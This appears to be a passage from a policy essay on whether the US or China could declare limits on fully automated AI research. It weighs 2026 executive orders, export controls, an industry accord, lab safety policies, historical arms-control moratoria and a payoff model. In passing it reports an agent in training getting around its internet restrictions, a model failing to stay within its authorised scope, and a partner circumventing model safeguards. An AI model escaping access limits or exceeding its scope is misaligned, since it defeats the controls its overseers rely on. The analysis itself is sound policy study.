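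Rivals may not draw the lawyers' distinction between a state and its companies. Patell and Guest expect the American government to buy important capabilities from companies, and it had already made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also think the two may grow closer, and that rivals may believe they are close even if they are not. They quote a study by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. DeepMind was a London company with an American owner, but these researchers apparently gave little weight to its corporate structure.

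This evidence concerns military researchers and one company, and the leadership in Beijing may see things differently. But Yuyuantantian's demand that Washington prove its companies were under control also assumed that the government was responsible for them. An American official who argued that a laboratory was private would have to explain why the government had not stopped it. By late 2026 it was also harder to claim that the government had no way to do so.

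### What Washington could use

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created the nearest thing to an official American threshold. It directed agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise mandatory licensing for developing or releasing a model.

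Because the threshold is classified, it cannot tie the government's hands in Fearon's sense. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, complains that the public will not know where the line is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. Voters can't punish a government for ignoring a line they can't see, and a rival can't use it to judge whether American laboratories have gone too far. The White House has also kept the framework for applying the threshold secret. It completed the framework in August, according to a September report by CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and had not published it by mid-October.

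A government has good reason to keep its tests secret, since an adversary could use them to learn which attacks the government can detect. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long combined secret assessment methods with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key. A government could likewise publish an AI threshold while keeping its tests secret.

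Companies may not be entirely free to refuse a voluntary arrangement. Mondaq expects that the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage could make participation almost mandatory, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. It said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

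Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could also compel a company. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to share its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, with any foreign national anywhere. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government said that a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, had found a way around the safeguards that kept Fable from using the full capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic called the methods simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses, but it disabled customer access to both models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after working with Anthropic to analyse Fable.

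The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for a particular activity. Just Security noted that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, and thought its legal authority was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reported that the letter cited a section of that act on emerging technologies essential to national security. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told members of Congress that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reported.

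This is a fairly convincing demonstration of power, since one letter took the company's best models away from its customers for nearly three weeks. But the letter concerned access to finished models, and a laboratory approaching full automation may keep its best model to itself. Export controls could disrupt that laboratory by shutting out its foreign researchers, but they would not obviously stop the remaining American staff, or an AI system already running on the company's own computers, from continuing the work. The government would have to stretch export controls well beyond their use in June to apply them to automated research itself.

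The most prominent agreement with the industry also lacks a stopping point. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing event, the vice president said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

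The accord became more specific in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting with officials to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will publish a timetable for controls in areas such as cyber and biological security, and will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

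An auditor with good access could be very useful to a government that had declared a threshold on automated research, because it could independently check figures like Anthropic's on how much of its research is led by AI. But auditors can enforce a limit only if there is one, and these deadlines concern procedures. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump calls the accord morally binding. The task force that handles it, under the intelligence chief Jay Clayton, is also meant to keep the United States ahead in superintelligence, so it might be reluctant to tell the leading companies to stop.

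State law regulates the laboratories a little more closely. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they use outside assessors and report critical safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which could include models that do research. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, takes effect in January 2027. These laws can bring a dangerous project to official attention, and California can fine a company that breaks its rules, but the California act does not forbid companies to automate their research. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal bill that De Mooy describes, would add independent audits and security testing, but it had not become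 law when she wrote in August.

The US government could therefore delay a release, restrict foreign access or ask companies to cooperate, and they would probably cooperate a lot if it asked firmly. None of these measures specifically forbids a company from letting AI systems design their successors. A president who declared a threshold that applied to American companies as well as rivals would have to rely on pressure and contested readings of existing law, or ask Congress for a new law.

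### What Beijing could use

China's rules are compulsory, while the American framework is voluntary. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Most general-purpose chatbots fall into this category. Regulators can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

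But the same measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The rules would not apply to a Chinese laboratory that fully automated its research but released nothing. They grew out of China's controls on online content, and many of their requirements concern the content a model produces for users, so they give Beijing strong control over chatbots but much less over what happens inside a laboratory.

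The Chinese government has close ties to the leading laboratories and few legal challenges to fear from them, so it may not need a published rule to stop a company. A private instruction might work faster in China than a new law would in the United States, but Washington could not tell whether the instruction existed or when Beijing had withdrawn it. A weaker American law that anyone can read may therefore reassure a rival more than China's greater control would.

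### What companies did at their own thresholds

AI companies have been setting thresholds for themselves for several years, and in 2026 two of them had to decide what to do about theirs. Their position resembled that of a state that has declared a threshold, because they had declared lines in public, valued their reputations and faced competitors who might not wait. However, no foreign government was relying on their commitments.

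In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason is much the same as the one behind a conditional declaration. If a company stops alone while others are close behind, it loses its position and the technology arrives anyway. This argument is reasonable, but it applied equally when Anthropic made the original pledge. The pledge lasted until the disadvantages of keeping it seemed too great, which is roughly what we would expect from the comparison of losses and gains.

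On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, for cyber capability. Two days later, without changing the threshold, it began giving the model to selected customers, with wider access to follow. It considered this acceptable because it could restrict the dangerous uses. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. Under this approach, a company whose model crosses a threshold must add safeguards but need not stop. A foreign government that had understood "Critical" to mean "do not build" would therefore have been mistaken, though the approach may be sensible for cyber capability, which is also useful for defence.

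On the other hand, laboratories have sometimes paused their own work. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. According to *Path to Astra*, the company also stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

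These decisions were costly, which counts against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI gave up a major release while its rivals were still selling theirs. But most of the pauses came after an incident or a worrying test, rather than because a company had crossed a line it had announced in advance. Companies also chose how long to pause and when to resume. Frightening incidents seem to have stopped them more effectively than numerical thresholds or labels, perhaps because a company can't as easily argue that the danger is theoretical after its own model has broken into somebody's computers. A government might behave the same way, and let its laboratories approach a declared threshold until something went wrong.

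Unlike Anthropic, Congress could require OpenAI and Google to pause too. If all three had to stop at the same line, none would lose ground to another by obeying, which would remove the domestic part of the reason Anthropic gave. But the requirement would not slow a laboratory in China, and an American government worried about its lead would then face the choice that Anthropic faced in February.

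## What happened when states declared limits that touched their own programmes

Governments faced similar choices long before AI, mostly over weapons. Some declared limits that stopped their own scientists as well as a rival's, while others set limits that didn't affect their own programmes. The useful questions in each case are who was closest to the limit, whether the state that declared it was also bound by it, whether rivals followed, and what happened later.

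In nearly all of these cases, unlike in automated AI research, at least one state had already crossed the line before anyone declared it. A country that has exploded a hundred bombs gives up relatively little by promising not to explode another, because it keeps its remaining bombs and most of what it learned. A laboratory that stopped short of automating its research would be giving up a capability it had never had.

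### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to Burr and Montford's introduction to declassified American documents, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). Fallout frightened people around the world, particularly after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. President Eisenhower thought halting tests would improve his country's image. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials wanted to continue because they believed testing kept the United States ahead.

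The Soviet Union stopped testing first, at the end of March 1958. The timing suited it, since it had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one. On 22 August, when most of the American series was over, Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too, with talks on a permanent ban to open on 31 October. All three countries then fitted in more tests during September and October, so the Soviet halt lasted only about six months.

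After that, the United States refrained from testing for longer than Eisenhower had promised. In 1959 he extended the moratorium by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, Time reported. At the end of that year he announced that the country was free to resume testing but would give notice first. It then went another twenty months without a test. When Kennedy took office in 1961, whether to resume dominated his administration's arms control discussions, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Both presidents probably didn't want to be the first to end the moratorium while the talks continued. This restraint is fairly good evidence of self-binding, because the formal promise had lapsed and the military wanted to test.

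The test-ban talks stalled over verification. In 1958 scientists from both sides had agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They had not settled who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection. American officials first wanted about 20 inspections a year and later thought 8 to 10 would be enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet Union would accept two or three at most. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A state that is behind in AI might refuse inspectors for the same reason, even if it was keeping its promise.

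The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. Two years earlier it had promised not to test unless the Western powers did, but France had never joined the moratorium and had exploded its first bomb in 1960. Moscow treated the French tests as Western ones. This interpretation was convenient for Moscow, but the promise allowed it because it did not make clear whose tests would count. A conditional declaration on AI would have the same weakness if a company in an allied country crossed the threshold.

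Kennedy ordered underground tests within about two weeks. He had also pledged not to resume testing in the air, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and he kept that pledge until the spring of 1962. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, so the moratorium may have postponed many tests without preventing them.

In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space but allowed them underground, so all three could keep improving their weapons. This limit lasted and ended most of the fallout, but Burr and Montford point out that it also made underground testing routine.

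Kennedy also hoped to use the treaty against China, which had not yet tested. His advisers considered military action against China's nuclear programme, and he told his negotiator to find out whether the Soviet Union might help. Khrushchev did not respond to the hints. China refused to sign and exploded its first bomb in October 1964. France also refused, and kept testing in the atmosphere until it made the statements that the International Court of Justice found binding in 1974. The treaty applied the same rule to everyone, but to Beijing it looked like an agreement among states that had already finished the tests China still needed.

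### The Soviet moratorium of 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev began another unilateral halt to nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. It covered underground tests, the only kind the 1963 treaty allowed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* says he extended it first to the end of March 1986 and then until the next American test. The United States tested on 10 April, and the Soviet news agency announced the next day that the moratorium was over. After the Chernobyl accident, however, Gorbachev extended it to August and then to 1 January 1987.

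The Reagan administration never joined Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests. A State Department spokesman said a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. The White House regarded nuclear weapons as an important part of its deterrent and had new ones to develop. It also wanted better verification before accepting any limits on testing. In a December 1985 statement, the administration recalled that the president had invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American explosion with their own instruments (Reagan Library, 1985).

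The refusal embarrassed Washington. Time's *Disarming Tiff* described a public relations advantage for Moscow that American officials had hoped would fade quickly. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, then dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik that October. The moratorium therefore put some domestic political pressure on the American government, but too little to change its policy.

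The Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986) is a translation of a secret memorandum that senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, sent to the Communist Party's Central Committee on 8 December 1986. They thought the moratorium had been of great political importance. But the United States had carried out 23 tests in the meantime, and they feared that more restraint might harm Soviet security.

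Soviet officials therefore planned to end the moratorium while keeping the credit for it. The Soviet Union would wait for the first American test of 1987, offer to stop again whenever the United States did, and keep its own tests to roughly the number it had carried out before the moratorium. The officials proposed releasing the statement at the end of a week, when Western news organisations covered world events most fully.

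The public version, which the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported eleven days later, was more indignant in tone. It put the number of American tests at 24, perhaps because the United States had tested again since the memorandum, and warned of "grave damage" to Soviet security. The United States tested early in February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed later that month.

Gorbachev had bound his country to the halt for more than eighteen months, including most of a year after the United States had met his condition for ending it. The memorandum suggests that his government would have lost something by testing again, but it also records when officials thought that continuing the halt would lose them more. Both countries stopped testing in the early 1990s, probably much more because the Cold War was ending than because of the example set in 1985.

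### The renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare for the United States without asking for anything in return. His statement, held in the Meselson Archive, the papers of a Harvard biologist who had argued for the decision, also limited American research to defensive work such as immunisation. Nixon asked the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks, and it had destroyed them by 1973.

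The United States probably had the most advanced programme at the time, or one close to it. But biological weapons are slow and depend on the weather, and a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them. They were also cheap enough for poorer countries to copy, so a superpower had some interest in making them unacceptable. In the same statement, Nixon made a weaker promise about lethal chemical weapons, which armies considered more useful. He promised only not to use them first.

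Other countries appeared to follow. The Biological Weapons Convention, based on a British proposal, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned developing or possessing biological weapons but had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official records. At about the same time, it expanded its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also did medical work.

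In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but outsiders could not prove it for years. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the Russian programme in 1992.

Soviet scientists were no better at judging the Americans. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the United States was still secretly making biological weapons until he visited its former sites in 1991. The American promise was genuine, unconditional and more than twenty years old by then. If he was typical, it had not reassured the people it was most important to reassure, because they had no way to check it.

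Of these cases, this one is the most like AI in how hard it was for outsiders to tell what a laboratory was doing. A fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory that has handed its research over to AI systems may look much like one that has not. But the cheating does not seem to have harmed the United States, because it had other means of deterrence. A state that stayed below an AI threshold while a rival secretly crossed it might lose far more.

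### Destructive anti-satellite tests

On 18 April 2022 the United States promised "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent" missile tests against satellites. Direct-ascent missiles launch from the Earth and strike their target. *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Kimball, 2022) describes the United States as the first spacefaring country to declare such a ban. Russia had destroyed one of its own old satellites five months earlier, and a White House official later said this had spurred the administration to act.

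The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had shot down a satellite in 2008 with a modified missile defence interceptor, and SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) says that the pledge made official what had been implicit policy since then. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the United States had not stated an intention to field a dedicated anti-satellite missile since the Cold War, and that the pledge's wording did not entirely rule out developing one. The United States also relies heavily on satellites that debris could hit. The Defense Department was among the pledge's earliest supporters, whereas in 1959 it had objected to extending the nuclear test moratorium.

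The United States also took the idea to the United Nations. In December 2022, the General Assembly passed *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), a resolution supporting such pledges, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. These three are the only countries besides the United States to have demonstrated the weapon.

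Voting for the resolution did not commit a country to anything. By October 2023 only 37 states, including the United States, had made the pledge themselves, according to Sooi's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023), which draws on official statements and interviews with representatives or experts from a small number of countries. A South African interviewee said that developing countries often lacked the technical and legal expertise to judge such a commitment. The Philippine interviewee thought that the countries with the weapons should be the ones to give up testing them. That is reasonable, but the United States was the only country with the weapons that had pledged to do so.

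Russia and China joined five other governments in calling the pledge a step in the right direction but insufficient. Russian diplomats also complained that some states would be left without a shield while others kept a sword, because the United States had proposed the limit only after successful tests of its own. China's representatives called the pledge a "cheat move" and objected that it left states free to develop, produce and use the weapons. Iran called the proposal hypocritical.

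Russia and China preferred their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space. France replied that their draft did not cover threats launched from the ground, such as the missiles in question. Each side gave a principled reason for starting with the limit that constrained the other more.

Russia and China had already tested successfully, so it is unclear what they would have lost by agreeing to the pledge. An expert on China's position told Sooi that states with the capability had no reason to test again just to prove it worked. They might still want to test in a crisis to show determination, and a pledge would make that harder. The expert also doubted that the pledge would restrain the United States, which had presented the 2008 interception as protecting people on the ground and had never called it a weapons test.

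States have perhaps found it easier to avoid destructive anti-satellite tests than to promise to avoid them. Samson and Brett (2026), in *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, mention no new destructive test among the year's main developments, and found that only non-destructive methods were in use against satellites in active conflicts. They also mention reports that China may have a new direct-ascent interceptor. Of the 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from past tests, 2,773 were still in orbit, and any of these could hit a Chinese satellite as easily as an American one. This risk may explain the restraint better than the pledge does. The expert on China thought international pressure and legal liability had already discouraged tests before the Americans proposed anything.

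### Human control of nuclear weapons

The nearest precedent involving AI concerns human control of nuclear weapons. In a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in 2022, the United States, Britain and France undertook to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. They described this as long-standing policy, so no programme had to stop. In May 2024 an American official invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

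Russia did not join either statement. It inherited a Soviet system, often called Perimeter or Dead Hand, that was meant to pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. Accounts differ on how much of it is automatic.

China's agreement was a success for a declaration that the three Western governments had applied to themselves, but it was narrower than their 2022 paper. The paper also covered actions that inform a decision, which could include an AI system's analysis of radar signals, while the Lima statement mentioned only the decision. A president could therefore comply with the Lima statement while acting within minutes on a warning that no human had checked.

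None of the four countries that made these statements had announced a wish to let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say which was closest to doing so. Leaders have little reason to hand their most important power to a machine, and they benefit if rival leaders keep theirs too. Neither the United States nor China accepted inspection as part of the Lima statement. China may have agreed to the statement because it gave up nothing by doing so. If so, the statement is weak evidence that China would accept a limit on automated research, which could require it to give up a great deal.

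### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and India

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, has maintained a double standard for more than half a century. It allows nuclear weapons only to the five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and so had already done what it forbids the other members to do. The five promised not to help other states get nuclear weapons and, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they set no date.

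India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its governments have argued that the treaty permanently divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, and that it makes the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states look legitimate without requiring anyone to dismantle them. India also had a practical reason to refuse, because China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, just early enough to qualify as one of the five. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. Pakistan and Israel, which also never joined, have nuclear weapons too, as does North Korea, which joined and then announced its withdrawal in 2003.

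Almost every other country has accepted the bargain, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. A country that gave up the bomb gained some assurance that its neighbours would too, with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to check, and it could obtain civil nuclear technology. Many members already had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about most things, but both wanted the treaty and together had a lot of influence over who joined.

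India's objection was strong, but it didn't make the five disarm. The world's nuclear stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000 by 2025, mostly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War. Critics have quoted the promise in Article VI at every review conference, but it is difficult to identify a weapon that a state dismantled as a result. In 2008 the United States even helped India obtain an exemption from the rules on nuclear trade without requiring it to sign the treaty, and the treaty survived despite that inconsistency.

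### Iran's enrichment

Several nuclear-armed states have also tried to limit how far Iran can enrich uranium, a process that makes fuel for power stations and, if taken further, material for bombs. Iran is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and says the treaty gives it a right to enrich for peaceful purposes. It often points out that Israel, which has threatened it over enrichment, has never signed the treaty and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons.

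At the United Nations in September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a cartoon of a bomb and said Iran must not finish accumulating the medium-enriched uranium it would need for a weapon. Over the following year Iran kept its stock below the amount that analysts usually thought enough for one bomb, partly by converting some of it into a less convenient form. It also kept installing centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Iran seems to have taken the line seriously while moving closer to a bomb by a route the line did not cover. MIRI has much the same fear about AI thresholds.

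In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to accept close inspection, in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year and had reached 60% by 2021, close to the 90% typically used in weapons. Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, after which inspectors could no longer account for all of its enriched uranium.

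The states that set the limits never applied them to themselves, but accusations of a double standard did not stop them from acting. Russia and China, which had little sympathy for American leadership, voted for United Nations sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. They could point to Iran's own promise, as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to accept inspection and not to build a bomb. It also mattered that Iran was much weaker than the countries threatening it, which meant it could complain about their weapons but not bomb their laboratories.

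### The cases compared

| Case | Nearest the line | Did the declarer bind itself? | Did rivals follow? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | United States, Soviet Union and Britain, all already testing | Yes, if the others did | Yes, for nearly three years, but France did not | Soviet tests resumed in 1961, and a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
| Nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Soviet Union and United States, both already testing | Yes, for over 18 months | No | Soviet tests resumed in 1987, and both sides stopped in the early 1990s |
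| Biological weapons, 1969 | United States and Soviet Union, both with programmes | Yes, unconditionally | In public only | The secret Soviet programme grew, and Russia admitted it in 1992 |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | United States, Russia, China and India, all of which had tested | Yes, for destructive tests | Many allies did, but Russia, China and India did not | No new destructive test reported by early 2026, though development continued |
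| Human control of nuclear use, 2022–24 | Unclear | Yes, by restating existing policy | China did in part, Russia did not | No inspection |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The five recognised nuclear states, already over it | Only to negotiate disarmament | Most states joined, but India refused | Four more states have nuclear weapons |
| Iran's enrichment | The states making the threats, already over it | No | Iran accepted limits in 2015 | The deal broke down, and Israel and the United States attacked in 2025 |

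These cases are hand-picked, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. They also all involve a declaration. A government that considered making one and decided against it would usually leave little record, even though it might have had the best reasons for its decision.

Declaring a limit is clearly easier for a state that has finished its own tests, because it gives up less, but that does not give rivals a reason to follow. Whether a rival follows seems to depend on whether it has finished testing too. The United States joined the halt in 1958 only when its own series was nearly complete, and it refused in 1985 because it still had weapons to test. China had not tested at all in 1963. Even having finished was not enough in 2022, when Russia and China had both shown that they could hit a satellite but still wanted to keep the option.

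Being able to see violations does more to keep a limit in place than to get states to agree to it. The Soviet Union could easily sign the biological weapons treaty because nobody would be able to see whether it complied, and China could agree to human control in Lima without opening a command centre. But when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, everyone knew immediately. Kennedy could respond within weeks, and he had not had to spend the previous years guessing whether the Soviet Union was testing.

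Low military value is probably the most important of the three. The most widely adopted limits did not restrict what the powerful states most wanted, such as underground testing, missile development or the final word on a nuclear launch. Biological weapons are a partial exception because the two superpowers valued them very differently. Nixon's generals could do without them, but the Soviet leadership evidently thought they were worth a large secret programme.

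Fully automated AI research has none of these advantages. Neither the leading state nor the trailing one has achieved it, a foreign government would struggle to detect it, and its military value might be enormous. For cyber capability, however, OpenAI has already announced a model at its own highest level. If the United States now declared a threshold there, it would resemble the anti-satellite pledge, and China could make the same complaint about swords and shields. The comparison would make the United States look more restrained than it is, though, because it promised not to test its missiles again, while OpenAI's customers are still using the model.

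Like fallout and orbital debris, an AI system that escaped control could harm countries that had no part in creating it. Countries in that position cast most of the votes for the anti-satellite resolution. They could already count the debris, and in the 1950s they could measure fallout, but so far they have much less evidence of the danger from AI. The break-in at Hugging Face is perhaps the closest example, and a worse incident might do more to build support for a limit than any declaration.

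The one-sided cases are less encouraging for a state that wants to exempt its own laboratories than their long survival suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its weaker members, including Iran, something in return for their promises. China has made no such promise about AI research, can retaliate against American companies, and would want to know what it would get in exchange.

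## Why expected reciprocity leads states to declare, stay vague or stay silent

A state that stops its own laboratories at a threshold it sets mainly hopes its rival will hold back in return, but it has to decide before it knows whether the rival will. Reciprocity means answering restraint with restraint and violation with violation. A government that expects reciprocity has a reason to declare a threshold. If it expects its rival to carry on regardless, it has a reason to say nothing, even if it thinks the research is dangerous.

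### A model of the leading state's choice

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A leading state is thinking about declaring a line at fully automated AI research. It can stay silent, declare the line and keep to it, or declare the line and let its own laboratories cross it. Its choice depends on four quantities:

- b is the benefit of having a restrained rival.
- r is the chance that the rival holds back if the state declares the line and keeps to it.
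- k is the cost of stopping the state's own laboratories.
- h is the penalty for crossing its own line, such as lost support abroad or anger at home.

If staying silent is worth zero, declaring the line and keeping to it is worth rb − k on average, so it is better than silence when rb is greater than k.

Suppose that a government gains 100 points if its rival shows restraint and loses 40 by stopping its own project. If it sees a 60% chance of restraint, it expects to gain 60 − 40 = 20 points, so it should declare. A government that sees a 20% chance expects to lose 20 points, so it should stay silent. The two governments agree about how dangerous the rival's project is and how much stopping their own would hurt, so their choices differ only because they expect different behavior from the rival. With these numbers, a government should declare if it thinks the chance of restraint is above 40%.

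A state that declares the line and then crosses it loses h if its rival ignores the warning. But the warning can still work, because the rival may fear sanctions or sabotage whatever the declarer's own laboratories are doing. Let w be the chance that a one-sided warning restrains the rival. Declaring and crossing is then worth wb − h. The table holds b constant at 100, k at 40 and w at 15%.

| Chance that keeping the line brings restraint (r) | Penalty for crossing (h) | Stay silent | Declare and keep | Declare and cross |
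|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 0 | +20 | −15 |
| 20% | 30 | 0 | −20 | −15 |
| 20% | 10 | 0 | −20 | +5 |

A pessimistic government stays silent when hypocrisy is expensive. If hypocrisy is cheap, it warns its rival and carries on with its own research.

Keeping the line is better than crossing it when (r − w)b is greater than k − h. Self-restraint therefore helps a state only to the extent that it makes the rival more likely to hold back than the threat alone would. A state that is very confident of its power to punish has less reason to bind itself. For example, if r is 60% and the threat alone has a 55% chance of working, crossing is worth 25 points and keeping only 20.

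The government can also reconsider later. If the rival ignores the declaration, the government loses 40 by staying below the line and 30 by crossing it, so it crosses. A penalty of 50 for crossing would keep it below the line, which is the purpose of tying hands, but it would then have to hold back while its rival went ahead. A penalty large enough to make the promise believable therefore also makes the government wary of declaring.

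### Whether the rival would rather hold back

The model holds r fixed, but r depends on what the rival wants. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of contest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a declaration could do little to raise r. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race.

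They think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because even the winner risks a war, losing control of the system, or handing so much power to the few people who run it that its own democracy fails. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with nothing. (Their table fits their explanation only if the second player's payoff comes first in each pair.)

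If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better when p is above about 11%. That low threshold is encouraging, but it depends on the high payoff assigned to mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50%.

Katzke and Futerman consider a public statement a fairly weak way to commit a state, and doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to the state's survival. They think a declaration could still help by making the rival more confident that the declarer will stop, especially if the rival can check.

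The argument is meant to answer people who favour racing, and it adopts their assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. It shows that anyone who holds those beliefs should also fear the race. A government that expects to win safely, or doubts that superintelligence is coming, has different payoffs from those in the table, and its rival can't assume otherwise.

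### Being ahead and being behind

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the frontrunner's and the laggard's decisions separately. Each state has a point at which it fears loss of control enough to pause if its rival pauses too, and another at which it would pause even if its rival continued. These points vary with the gap between the two states' capabilities.

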